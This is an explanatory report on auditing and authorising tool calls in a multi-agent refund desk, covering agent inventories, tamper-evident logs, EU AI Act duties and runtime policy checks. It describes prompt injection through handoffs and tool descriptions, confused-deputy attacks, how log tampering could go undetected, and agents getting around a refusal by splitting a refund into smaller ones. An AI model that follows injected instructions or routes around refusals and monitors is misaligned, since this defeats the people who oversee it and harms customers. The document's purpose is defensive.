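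The gain from a typical export could well be smaller. Chen and colleagues' metadata includes source code and full prompts, and they removed all of it at once, so we can't tell how much the tool lists or the structure of the system contributed. They also assign blame by role. If a later agent had the job of catching an earlier agent's mistake, they blame the later agent. An analyst without metadata may not know which agent had that job, so part of the gain could come from this rule.

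The main results also assume that the analyst knows the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, accuracy fell from 66% to 59% in identifying the agent and from 30% to 26% in identifying the step. Someone who monitors live refunds usually doesn't have the answer, because nobody has yet established which Tom Reed should get the money.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find in one of the three systems, Magentic-One. The analyst found the right step in 8% of cases when the mistake was in the first third of the run, and in 52% when it was in the last third. For example, a bad account match at the start of a conversation may look harmless until the refund is sent.

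None of these experiments measures how much structured metadata by itself helps a human overseer. In Who&When and TraceElephant, people established the correct answers, but neither study compared reviewers with and without a metadata record. A company could run that comparison by giving two groups of reviewers the same traces, adding the record for only one group, and using Reid and colleagues' four measures. The traces should include cases where every handoff was permitted but a refund went to the wrong account, because reviewers who see that every handoff matches the record may stop looking for other mistakes.

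## What can an auditor establish from these records?

Months after a refund went to the wrong Tom Reed, an auditor may have to explain how it happened. If the company has archived its metadata records, she can usually establish what the developers had declared the support desk could do that day, and what they had changed beforehand. With a tamper-evident log, she can also establish that nobody has altered the recorded events. The log alone won't show that the company recorded every event, or that each entry was true when the software wrote it.

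### Five questions about one refund

| Question | Where to look | How the answer can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which version ran? | The version in the trace, matched to an archived record | Somebody edited a prompt and kept the old version number |
| What was it authorised to do? | The agent bill of materials for that version, and the policy in force | A developer declared a tool or credential incorrectly |
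| What had changed? | A comparison with the previous version | The change was in code that the record doesn't cover |
| Who approved the change? | The company's change log | The approver saw an earlier draft |
| Is the evidence intact? | A tamper-evident log | An event never reached the log |

A hash can connect the first four answers. Suppose the company hashes the whole record for each release, the manager who approves the release signs that hash, and the software writes it into every trace. The auditor can then check that the March run's trace identifies the design the manager approved. A version number can't show this, because two different drafts can both be called version 15.

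### What an agent bill of materials adds

Wang and colleagues, whose AgentFlow extracts graphs from source code, want an agent bill of materials to show which agents can call which tools, which resources those tools reach, how information spreads through memory, and which guards protect high-impact actions. A software bill of materials doesn't show that a component can move money, and neither does an AI bill of materials, which adds models, datasets and training environments.

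*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) presents a working format of this kind. The format refers to existing software and AI inventories for packages and models, and adds fields for what the agent may do. For Billing, the main entries might look like this.

| Subject | What AgentRiskBOM covers | Possible entry for Billing |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Source, description, permissions, side effects and risk tier | `issue_refund`, from the payment provider, moves money |
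| Data reach | Data classification, retrieval sources and trust labels | Invoices, and account details passed on by Records |
| Approvals | Autonomy level, approval rules and emergency stop | A person approves each refund |
| Credentials | Scope, storage and rotation | Payment key, refunds only |
| Memory | Type, retention and access control | None |
| Audit evidence | Which prompts, tool calls, retrievals, approvals and memory writes the system logs, and for how long | Tool calls and approvals, kept for one year |

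Other fields cover the agent's owner, model, prompt hashes, sandboxing and delegation to other agents. The provenance fields show what generated the record and from which version of the code. The company would still need its change log to show who approved the release.

Developers can mark a field "unknown", "not applicable" or "inherited" from another inventory. An auditor who finds "unknown" next to Billing's credentials knows to ask about them.

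AgentRiskBOM also computes a risk score from six inputs: autonomy, the riskiest tool, data sensitivity, external exposure, persistence of memory and weak governance. Governance counts as weaker if, for example, a high-risk tool has no approval step, credentials are too broad or nobody controls changes to prompts. All six inputs come from the record, so an agent's score improves if its developer declares an approval step, even one that doesn't work.

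### Thirteen agents and 33 planted changes

Dutta and Moharir filled in the format for 13 open-source agents and frameworks, including AutoGPT, OpenHands, CrewAI and AutoGen. Seven combined high autonomy with high-risk tools. The mean risk score was 53.5 out of 100, and AutoGPT scored highest, at 71.

A second scoring formula ranked the agents in a similar order (rank correlation 0.73), but the two formulas gave the same label, such as "Moderate" or "High", to only six of the 13 agents (46%). The researchers recommend using the score to decide what to review first, and the result doesn't justify any stronger use.

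The researchers also compared what different inventory formats can represent. Out of 16 capabilities, their own format, AgentRiskBOM, scored 14, a software bill of materials 1 and an AI bill of materials 1.5. They chose the capabilities themselves, and only AgentRiskBOM scored anything on 13 of them. The comparison confirms that older inventories lack fields for agents' authority, but no reviewers took part, so it doesn't show that the new fields help people find more problems.

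The test of version comparison is more relevant to auditors. The researchers planted 33 changes in the records, such as a new tool, a missing approval step or disabled logging, and the software correctly identified all of them. Each change altered a structured field, so the software only had to compare two values. It would miss a change to a tool's code that did not change the record, as would a stored hash of the tool's definition.

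The format also includes a rating of whether investigators could reconstruct an incident, based on logging, retention, prompt control and similar fields. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100, and agents that answer from retrieved documents averaged 21.0. The ratings come from documented open-source projects. A company that deploys one may add better logs, but if it accepts the defaults, it could have very little evidence after an incident.

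### The ABOM proposal

Chu proposes a similar inventory, the Agent Bill of Materials (ABOM), but describes it as a conceptual specification. The supplementary material includes a schema and a validator, but there is no tool to generate an ABOM from a running system and no trial on real agents.

The ABOM mainly identifies components. It requires the model's name and version, a hash of the system prompt at loading, the prompt's origin, and each tool's name and version. Optional fields include a hash of the agent's initial memory and the date of a tool's last security review. If Billing's prompt changed in April, the prompt hashes from before and after the change would differ even if the version number didn't.

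Companies can't hash the weights of a closed model, because the provider keeps them. Chu suggests a certificate in which the provider ties the model's name to a particular version of its service. The auditor would have to rely on the provider's honesty, but the certificate would still be better than the model's name alone, which may have referred to two different models that year.

The ABOM covers tool permissions, but its published field list omits handoffs and human approvals. An auditor could use it to check whether the right prompt and tools were loaded in March, but would need something like AgentRiskBOM to learn whether a person had to approve the refund.

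Bhardwaj's SkillFortify inventories third-party extensions in CycloneDX, an established format for software bills of materials, so a company could process the inventory with software it already has. SkillFortify's lockfile also stores version constraints, security limits and the code analysis result for each extension. The auditor can therefore see the result as it stood when the company installed the extension.

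### Records gains a write tool

Suppose customers often ask the support desk to correct their email addresses, so a developer gives Records a tool for editing accounts. A comparison of the two versions might look like this, with minus signs marking removed lines and plus signs marking new ones.

```diff
  system: support_desk
- revision: 2026-10-05
+ revision: 2026-10-06
  agent: records
-   prompt_ref: records, version 4
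+   prompt_ref: records, version 5
    tools:
      search_customer_records, approval: none
+     update_customer_record, approval: none
-   credential: customer database, read
+   credential: customer database, read and write
    handoffs: billing
```

The handoffs haven't changed, and neither have Triage and Billing. A reviewer who looks only at Records would still miss most of the consequences.

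| Earlier approval | Reopen? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Records may use the customer database | Yes | The approval covered reading only |
| Triage may hand off to Records | Yes | Any customer's message can now lead to an edited account |
| Records may hand off to Billing | Yes | One run can edit an account and then request a refund on it |
| A manager's check is enough for refunds | Yes | The manager may check the refund against details that Records has just edited |
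| Traces may keep Records' tool arguments | Yes | The arguments can now include new email addresses |
| Billing may read invoices | No | The tool and its data are the same |

Two searches would find most of these. The first looks for every agent that can reach the new tool through handoffs, and it requires only the handoff graph. The second looks for every tool or person that relies on data the new tool can change. It requires data-flow information, which most exports don't contain.

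The new tool also lets one run leave notes for another in a customer's account. AgentRiskBOM has fields for memory, but a developer may not think of a customer database as an agent's memory and so may not list it there. The comparison would then show a new tool but no change in memory.

### Following an approval through retries

Comparing versions can show that refunds needed approval in March, but not whether a particular approval covered a particular payment. Suppose a manager approves a £35 refund, the program crashes after the payment, and the run resumes from a saved state. If the system accepts the old approval again, it pays the refund twice and the customer gets £70. A log that contains only "approved" next to each payment would not show that both payments relied on the same approval.

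In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) propose recording each approval's identifier and how many times the system has used that approval. The count has to be kept outside the conversation because a retry or rollback can erase part of the conversation.

As part of state-transfer auditing, the software around the model creates a record whenever information moves between the model's context, the session history, long-term memory and the outside environment, or from one agent to another. Each record includes hashes of the input and output, the source of the information, the person or component responsible, and the authority for the action. An ordinary tool log would miss many of these transfers. For example, when software summarises a long conversation to save space, the summary may omit a customer's instruction not to change her address. A record of her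 instructions before and after the summary would reveal the omission.

When one agent delegates to another, the software records the task, the information and permissions passed on, and the result. It can also check that the second agent has only permissions that the first one has. This check suits an agent that creates helpers, but not the support desk, where Triage has no tools and passes customers to agents that have them. Every legitimate refund would fail the check, so the company would have to compare Billing's permissions with the customer's request instead.

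Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 runs. Half contained planted faults, such as reused approvals, incomplete rollbacks and excess permissions for a second agent.

| What the software recorded | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry spans for AI agents | 23.3% | 35% | 10.8% |
| All transfers, without checks by a model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
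| All transfers, with checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The share of faulty steps identified fell from 98.3% to 48.3% without the fields that trace where information came from, and to 65% without the approval data and the identifiers that link saved states. The researchers designed both the records and the faults, so real failures would probably be harder to find. Even so, OpenTelemetry's spans have no standard fields for approval counts or for what a summary left out.

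### How a log becomes tamper-evident

This evidence is of little use in a dispute if the company can change it undetected. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes software that makes such changes detectable. The software stores each action as an event with eight parts: the proposed action, the verdicts of any guardrails, the human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the information sources, the code versions and the delegating agent. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because some providers' contracts may prohibit logging it.

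The recorder puts each event into a canonical form, as a publisher does before signing an Agent Card, then hashes it and includes that hash in the next event. The end of a refund's record might look like this, with invented four-character hashes (real ones have 64 characters).

```text
Event 1  Records hands off to Billing                        hash 3fa1
Event 2  Manager approves £35 refund   previous hash 3fa1    hash 9c04
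Event 3  Billing issues £35 refund     previous hash 9c04    hash b7e2
```

If somebody changes £35 to £350 in event 2, the event's hash no longer matches the value stored in event 3, 9c04. They could hide the change by recalculating the hash stored in event 3 and in every event after it.

To prevent that, the recorder groups events into batches, of 100 in the main tests. It hashes the events' hashes in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one value remains, the batch's Merkle root $M_t$. It combines this with the previous batch's final value to get

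$$R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1}),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two values. The recorder publishes $R_t$ somewhere the company can't alter it. If the company later rewrites an event, its recalculated value won't match the published one.

An auditor can check one refund without seeing the other 99 events in its batch. She needs the refund's record, about seven hashes from the batch and the published value. The recorder can also encrypt each event's content with a separate key, so the company can disclose the Tom Reed refund without disclosing other customers' messages.

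Bindschaedler and colleagues tried four kinds of tampering at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 events.

| Tampering | Chained hashes only | With batches | With published values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep a second version of the history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With only chained hashes, the verifier missed edits and deletions of the last event, because no later event contained its hash. The verifier raised no false alarms. The last row matters most when more than one company is involved, because without published values the company could show one consistent history to the marketplace and another to a regulator.

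The researchers publish the values on a blockchain. They estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Most companies won't need either network. The researchers accept that chained hashes and write-once storage are enough for internal audits, and that companies which already agree on an auditor may prefer a timestamping service. The support desk could also send each value to the marketplace, which would then have a copy that the company can't change.

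Structured events are also easier to search. In one planted incident, a text search of ordinary logs for guardrail decisions returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search of the structured field returned only that one. The researchers wrote both the incident and the queries, so results in real investigations will probably be less clean.

### An intact log can be incomplete or false

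If a developer adds code that calls the payment provider directly, the recorder never receives the event. The hashes will still match because they cover only what the recorder received, and the chain of published values will be unbroken because no batch is missing. The auditor should therefore compare the log with a record that somebody else keeps, such as the payment provider's own list of refunds.

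Hashes also preserve false entries. An entry reading "approved by manager 12" proves little if any program can write it, so Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the approval include a signature tying the manager to that particular action. They also warn that nobody can trust new entries once an attacker controls the machine that writes the log. If the recorder logs one event per second and publishes in batches of 100, the attacker could also rewrite up to 100 seconds of earlier, unpublished events. A company can widen that window by delaying publication, so someone outside the company should check that the values arrive on time.

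*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares a log of this kind to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes. Even if the crew is careful and honest, investigators would rather have a sealed recorder that the airline didn't build. The paper proposes adding evidence from security hardware, endorsed by the manufacturer and checked by an independent party, to show which platform produced the log. This would make it harder to replace the recorder with one that falsifies entries, but it wouldn't reveal that the manager approved a refund to the wrong Tom Reed, or that a logged tool description was false.

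### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's record-keeping duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. A support desk that explains invoices and issues refunds probably isn't high-risk, but if the same agents assessed customers' creditworthiness, they would generally fall under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. AI agents aren't a category on that list, as Chu notes, so the classification depends on what the company uses them for.

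| Subject | Duty for high-risk systems | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The provider writes it before release, keeps it up to date and retains it for ten years after release | 11 and 18 |
| Logging | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 12 |
| Human oversight | People can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it | 14 |
| Log retention | Providers and deployers keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period | 19 and 26 |

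These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 amendment, moved the start date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the amendment. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

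Systems on the market before these dates have a grace period and generally come under the rules only after a significant change in design. Comparing versions could help a company show whether it had made such a change. If the support desk were high-risk, Records' new write tool might well count as a significant change.

Under Annex IV of the Act, the technical documentation must describe how the system's software components build on or feed into each other, and how the system interacts with outside software. For a system with several agents, a handoff graph and a tool list would be sensible ways to provide this, but the Act does not require either, and a provider could use prose instead.

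Article 12 is just as general about logs, which must help identify risks and substantial modifications and support monitoring after release (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Only logs for remote biometric identification have a minimum list of contents, which includes the times of use and the people who verified the results. The article doesn't require chained hashes or any other tamper evidence.

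*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough to comply when people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This is a good reason to log handoffs and approvals, but Article 12 itself doesn't mention delegation. Chu finds a similar gap in the rules on human oversight, which don't specify at which steps of a 30-step run a person should be able to intervene.

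The retention period could also be too short. If a customer disputes a March refund in October, a company that keeps logs for only six months will already have deleted the March logs. The design documents from March would still exist, so the auditor could establish what the system was supposed to do but not what it did.

### Guidance from NIST and Australia

NIST, the US standards institute, recommends in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that organisations keep an inventory of their AI systems. Such an inventory could list the whole support desk as a single entry, without mentioning Billing or its refund tool. Chu also criticises the framework for not explaining how to manage coordination failures between agents.

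NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is closer to what an auditor needs. It covers inventories of system components, security reviews of changes before they go live, and protection of logs against alteration. It wasn't written for agents, so a company would have to decide to treat a prompt or a handoff as a component.

The report by Reid and colleagues for the Australian government is more specific. It recommends a graph of how information flows between agents, and identifiers that distinguish copies of the same agent. These recommendations are only advice, so an auditor who wants to hold the company to a handoff graph will need an internal policy or a contract that requires one.

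## How should these records inform permission decisions?

The records that show an auditor what the support desk could do in March can also help the person who sets its permissions decide what it may do tomorrow. They can show her every route to a refund, but they can't enforce her decision. Software has to check each call to `issue_refund` when it happens, including the actual invoice and amount, and several popular frameworks don't do this by default. Human approval isn't a reliable safeguard. In two experiments, people approved between 24% and 67% of the requests they should have refused, depending on how the software presented them.

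### Describing, exposing and authorising

The record describes `issue_refund` by listing the tool's name, inputs and effects. The company exposes the tool by adding it to Billing's tool list, which lets Billing's model produce calls to it. Software authorises a call when it approves a specific refund for a specific customer, in this case £35 on invoice 1042.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that developers often mistake exposing a tool to a model for authorising the model's calls to it. An input schema can reject "thirty-five" as an amount, but it would accept a stranger's invoice number, which has the same format as the customer's own. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *AGENTAO*, describe a runtime built around the distinction between exposure and authorisation, in which a model's tool call is only a proposal until the host application authorises it.

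Billing's declared purpose is evidence for a permission decision. It gives the company a reason to let Billing issue refunds and a reason to question any request to give it `delete_customer`. The declaration grants no authority, because otherwise anyone who could edit the text could give Billing new permissions. The same applies to an Agent Card. If the outside fraud-checking firm publishes a card with a refund skill, the company still has to decide whether to give that firm access to payments. A valid signature on the card shows only who made the claim.

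Unvalidated tool descriptions are also a weak basis for permission decisions. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) found that all 12 configurations it examined pass descriptions to the model without validating them. Software often doesn't enforce the rules written in prompts, either. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of agents' instruction files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching software control.

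### What Triage can reach

Triage has no tools, but its handoffs lead to agents that do. If $A(a)$ is the set containing agent $a$ and every agent that handoffs from $a$ can lead to, and $T(b)$ is the tool list of agent $b$, then the tools within reach of $a$ are

$$T^*(a) = \bigcup_{b \in A(a)} T(b).$$

For Triage, $A$ contains all three agents. Triage has no tools of its own, Records has `search_customer_records`, and Billing has `read_invoice` and `issue_refund`. Triage can therefore reach every tool in the system. A message sent to Triage can end up influencing a refund, even though Billing's model, not Triage, chooses the arguments.

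Suppose a reviewer finds this alarming and removes the handoff from Triage to Billing.

| Handoffs that remain | Tools within Triage's reach | What happens to refunds |
|---|---|---|
| All three | All three | Customers reach Billing directly or through Records |
| Triage → Records, Records → Billing | All three | Every customer goes through Records |
| Triage → Records only | `search_customer_records` | No customer can reach Billing |

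The change in the second row would put a verification check before every refund because, in the fuller record, the handoff from Records to Billing depends on the function `account_is_verified`. However, it would also send customers with a simple invoice question through an agent that searches the customer database, and it would leave Triage's reach unchanged.

The third row removes refunds from Triage's reach, but it also makes Billing useless. The support desk exists partly to refund customers who write to Triage, so no arrangement of handoffs can keep their messages away from `issue_refund` and still let the desk give refunds. The tool needs its own control that works whichever route the customer took.

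### Whose authority does Billing use?

When Billing receives a customer from Triage, it could act with its own rights, the sender's or the customer's.

| Rights that apply | What they permit | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Billing's own | The payment key can refund any invoice | One customer could obtain a refund on another's invoice |
| Triage's | Nothing, because Triage has no tools | Every legitimate refund fails |
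| The customer's | Reading their own invoices and asking for refunds | Customers can't issue refunds to themselves |

Many systems use the receiver's own rights because that takes no extra work. This can create a confused deputy, a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own. For example, a customer might tell Triage that a manager has approved a refund on invoice 2071, which belongs to someone else. Triage passes the conversation to Billing, whose key works for any invoice, including that one.

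Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, tested this kind of failure in LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw. In one experiment, a component that couldn't create files passed text containing an instruction to a component that could. The second component created a file in all four frameworks, although LangChain's had the wrong name. In another experiment, also in all four frameworks, an agent with access to a protected file disclosed its contents because an upstream agent had forwarded an attacker's request. When the researchers made the handoff check whether the sender had the right to delegate that action, the attack failed every time.

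These tests used one older model, GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers wrote some of the protective checks themselves, so the results can't be used to rank the frameworks. But they show why limiting Triage's tools isn't enough when Billing will act on whatever Triage sends.

The best answer for the support desk is probably a combination in which triage can request refunds but not issue them, and billing can issue them only on invoices that belong to the logged-in customer. The software should take the customer's identity from the login, because anyone can type a name or a claim of approval into a conversation. This rule would also have stopped the refund to the wrong Tom Reed.

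When an agent starts helpers of its own, the company can use the subset check that Shah and Kathrotia propose, and apply it at every step:

$$R_{\text{Billing}} \supseteq R_{\text{helper}} \supseteq R_{\text{helper's helper}}.$$

If Billing needs a helper to compare two charges, the helper can have `read_invoice` access to invoice 1042 and nothing else. Hidden instructions in the invoice can't make the helper pay anyone. They could still affect the text the helper returns to Billing, which does have the refund tool, so the refund itself still needs to be checked even when rights are narrowed at each step.

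### From rule to decision in Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks every tool call against a written policy before the tool runs. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, and can specify what happens when the system blocks a call. In slightly simplified notation, the policy for a customer with a duplicate £35 charge might be:

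```text
forbid issue_refund when not (amount <= 100), fallback: ask a person
allow  issue_refund when invoice_id == "1042" and amount <= 35
allow  read_invoice when invoice_id == "1042"
```

When Billing's model produces a tool call, Progent checks the rules for that tool, with forbid rules before allow rules. It applies the first rule whose conditions hold. If no rule applies, Progent blocks the call.

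| Call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund("1042", 35)` | Run it | The allow rule matches |
| `issue_refund("1042", 350)` | Ask a person | The forbid rule matches first |
| `issue_refund("2071", 35)` | Block it | No rule matches |
| `delete_customer("Reed")` | Block it | No rule mentions this tool |

A model helps write the rules for permission decisions but takes no part in the decisions themselves. At the start of a task, it drafts a policy from the user's request, before it has read any outside content. For the request "Invoice 1042 was charged twice", the draft might permit only `read_invoice` on that invoice. As the agent learns more, the model can propose updates, such as permission to refund £35.

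Hidden instructions in a tool's result could influence such a proposal, so Progent compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that settles questions about logical formulas. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, Progent applies the new policy $P'$ automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Any change that does more than narrow permissions is an expansion and needs approval. Adding the £35 refund would be an expansion, but lowering its limit to £20 would not. The developer can have a person approve expansions, or have the software accept or refuse all of them. An organisation can also write fixed rules that take priority over the model's, and the £100 limit belongs in those rules.

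Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two sets of attacks that hide instructions in the content an agent reads.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no defence | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo, initial policy only | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, with updates and every expansion accepted | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, with a person reviewing policies | 0% |
| ASB, no defence | 70.3% |
| ASB, with updates and every expansion accepted | 3.9% |

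The agents performed ordinary tasks about as well as before. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a human approver would have had little to do. In a test with a coordinator and six specialist agents in AutoGen, Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. That test applied a single policy to the whole system because all the agents worked for the same user, so it doesn't show how well separate policies for Triage and Billing would work.

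Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. The model that wrote the policy had permitted these tools because their descriptions were plausible. Policies the researchers wrote by hand reduced these attacks to zero.

The low rates also depend partly on how often attacks fool the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on delegation between agents, removes this dependence by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model were fully compromised, in 609 pairs of tasks and attacks. A company could test its own refund policy the same way, without having to invent a persuasive attack.

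*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on how good its policies are, and that an update might loosen those policies when a tool returns malicious text. The comparison of old and new policies answers the second objection, as long as the approver doesn't accept every update, but it doesn't answer the first.

Progent assumes that the user is honest, which matters a great deal for a support desk. The user there may be a customer who wants a stranger's refund, and a model that drafts a policy from "Please refund invoice 2071" may well allow it. Mellafe Zuvic, by contrast, requires that no part of a policy come from a model's output, even indirectly. This would be a heavy burden for a personal assistant, because nobody can write rules in advance for every errand. A support desk does the same few things all day,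 so the company can and should write its refund rules by hand.

### Do frameworks check arguments by default?

Shah and Kathrotia report that three agent frameworks limit which tools an agent can use but don't check the values in each call by default. The finding comes from Mellafe Zuvic's June 2026 audit of specific versions of the public code of LangChain and LangGraph (counted as one), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. Mellafe Zuvic looked for a check that runs after the model produces a call, examines the values and refuses the call if anything is wrong.

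| Framework | What it checks by default | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | That the tool exists and, usually, that its inputs have the right form | The model's values |
| LlamaIndex | That the tool exists | The model's values |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | A list of permitted actions and the scope of the payment key | Amount, customer, payment and similar values |

Developers can add human approval or their own checks in LangChain and LlamaIndex, but the audit covers what happens when they don't. It also left out Stripe's remote server, which may do more than the public code.

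Mellafe Zuvic simulated a compromised model making a LangChain call to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. With LangChain's default settings, the change went through in a mock payment system. ScopeGate, a checker he wrote, refused the same call because the account wasn't on a list of verified accounts. ScopeGate checks in order whether the policy covers the tool, whether restricted values are on their lists, whether the amount is a real number below the ceiling, and whether the call has a key that prevents accidental repeats. It refuses the call if any check fails or if the checker itself hits an error.

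ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could adapt to its refusals. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls. These are small tests by the tool's own developer, but they exposed a mistake in an early version. It rejected only amounts above the ceiling, so it let through the special value "not a number", which is never greater than anything. A refund rule should therefore require a valid amount within the limit, as the Progent example does, rather than just reject amounts above it.

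The finding still appears to hold for LangChain and LangGraph. Lazer and colleagues tested later versions and concluded that authorisation still depends on how developers configure the application. In all four frameworks they tested, an agent with permission only to summarise a report could be led to read a protected file. They didn't test LlamaIndex or Stripe's toolkit, so the June audit remains the best evidence on those two. Neither study covers OpenAI's SDK, which the support desk uses. The approval mark on `issue_refund` holds every refund for review, but the company would have to add any rule about whose invoice is being refunded. Shi and colleagues have connected Progent to this SDK with a wrapper around its agents, so adding such a rule need not require rebuilding the system.

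### What an approval request should show

Some refunds will still need a person's judgement. A useful request might look like this.

```text
Agent:       Billing (answers invoice questions and issues refunds)
Action:      issue_refund, £35 on invoice 1042
Path:        Triage → Records → Billing
Customer:    logged in as account 5518; invoice belongs to account 7302
Effect:      £35 goes to the card that paid invoice 1042
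Reversible:  yes, for one hour
```

The metadata record supplies the agent's purpose and whether staff can reverse the refund. The trace supplies the arguments and the path, and the company's own databases supply the two account numbers. None of this information should come from the model's own description of what it is doing, because an attacker who has misled the model can use that description to mislead the reviewer. The fourth line shows that this is the wrong Tom Reed. A company that can produce this line can also block the refund automatically, and should reserve human review for cases that a rule can't settle.

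*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such details help people make permission decisions. Eighty volunteers, each using one of four designs, made 12 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file called `report.csv`. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, but the agent had filled the file with raw invoice data several steps earlier.

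| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last design stated the combined effect in one place, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, but added no new information. This may have helped, though the uncertainty range for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two designs.

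The study was exploratory and tested neither handoff paths nor reversibility, so the case for showing them rests on argument. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing whether someone can recover from an action, since two actions of the same type can differ greatly in how recoverable they are. The consequence shown to a reviewer also has to be correct. Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software found 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would have no warning about the rest.

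### Fatigue, and rules that only say "ask"

More informative permission requests take longer to read, which matters when there are hundreds of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. Of those, 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved uninformative requests, which often showed a command without its effect on the files. Because the paper only covers reported problems, these figures don't show how often approval fails in ordinary use.

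In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested standing permission rules on 113 people from outside the software industry. Everyone supervised an assistant through the same simulated day, in which seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. For another, a model handled the harmless actions and passed the rest to the user. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

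| | Approve everything | Model passes on doubtful actions | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excess actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which put off the decision, and then approved two thirds of the excess actions they were prompted about. For example, 65% let the assistant read their bank transactions when prompted, compared with 35% of those who decided on each action individually.

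It isn't clear why. People who had chosen "never" didn't get these requests, so those who got them may have been more permissive to begin with. That can't explain the whole gap, because the group also blocked less when Yan counted everybody. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already been careful. Only the difference from the first group remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, and Yan recruited some of the third group separately. Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control, so a company shouldn't take its reviewers' confidence as evidence that they are catching mistakes.

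*Let the Agent Do It?* says that repeated approval may reflect habit or time pressure, not growing trust. Software shouldn't offer to approve the rest of a session automatically just because a manager has approved fifty refunds in a row.

A refusal also may not stop an agent, which will typically look for another way to finish the task. Progent's default message even suggests trying other tools or arguments. This helps when the agent has made a harmless mistake, but after a manager refuses a £90 refund, Billing might propose three £30 refunds instead. The software should link later requests on the same invoice to the refusal and show the refusal to whoever reviews them.

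### Approval by tool, by argument or by risk

Approval by tool means every call to `issue_refund` goes to a person and no call to `read_invoice` does. It is easy to understand and audit, and the company can set it up from the record alone. It suits tools with no routine use, such as one that deletes customers. For refunds, though, a £2 correction needs the same review as a £100 payment.

Approval rules can check a tool call's arguments, for example to let small refunds through and stop large ones. Because software compares the actual values, the result is the same every time, however persuasive the conversation was. But someone has to write and maintain the rules, and each rule checks one call at a time unless the software also keeps totals across calls.

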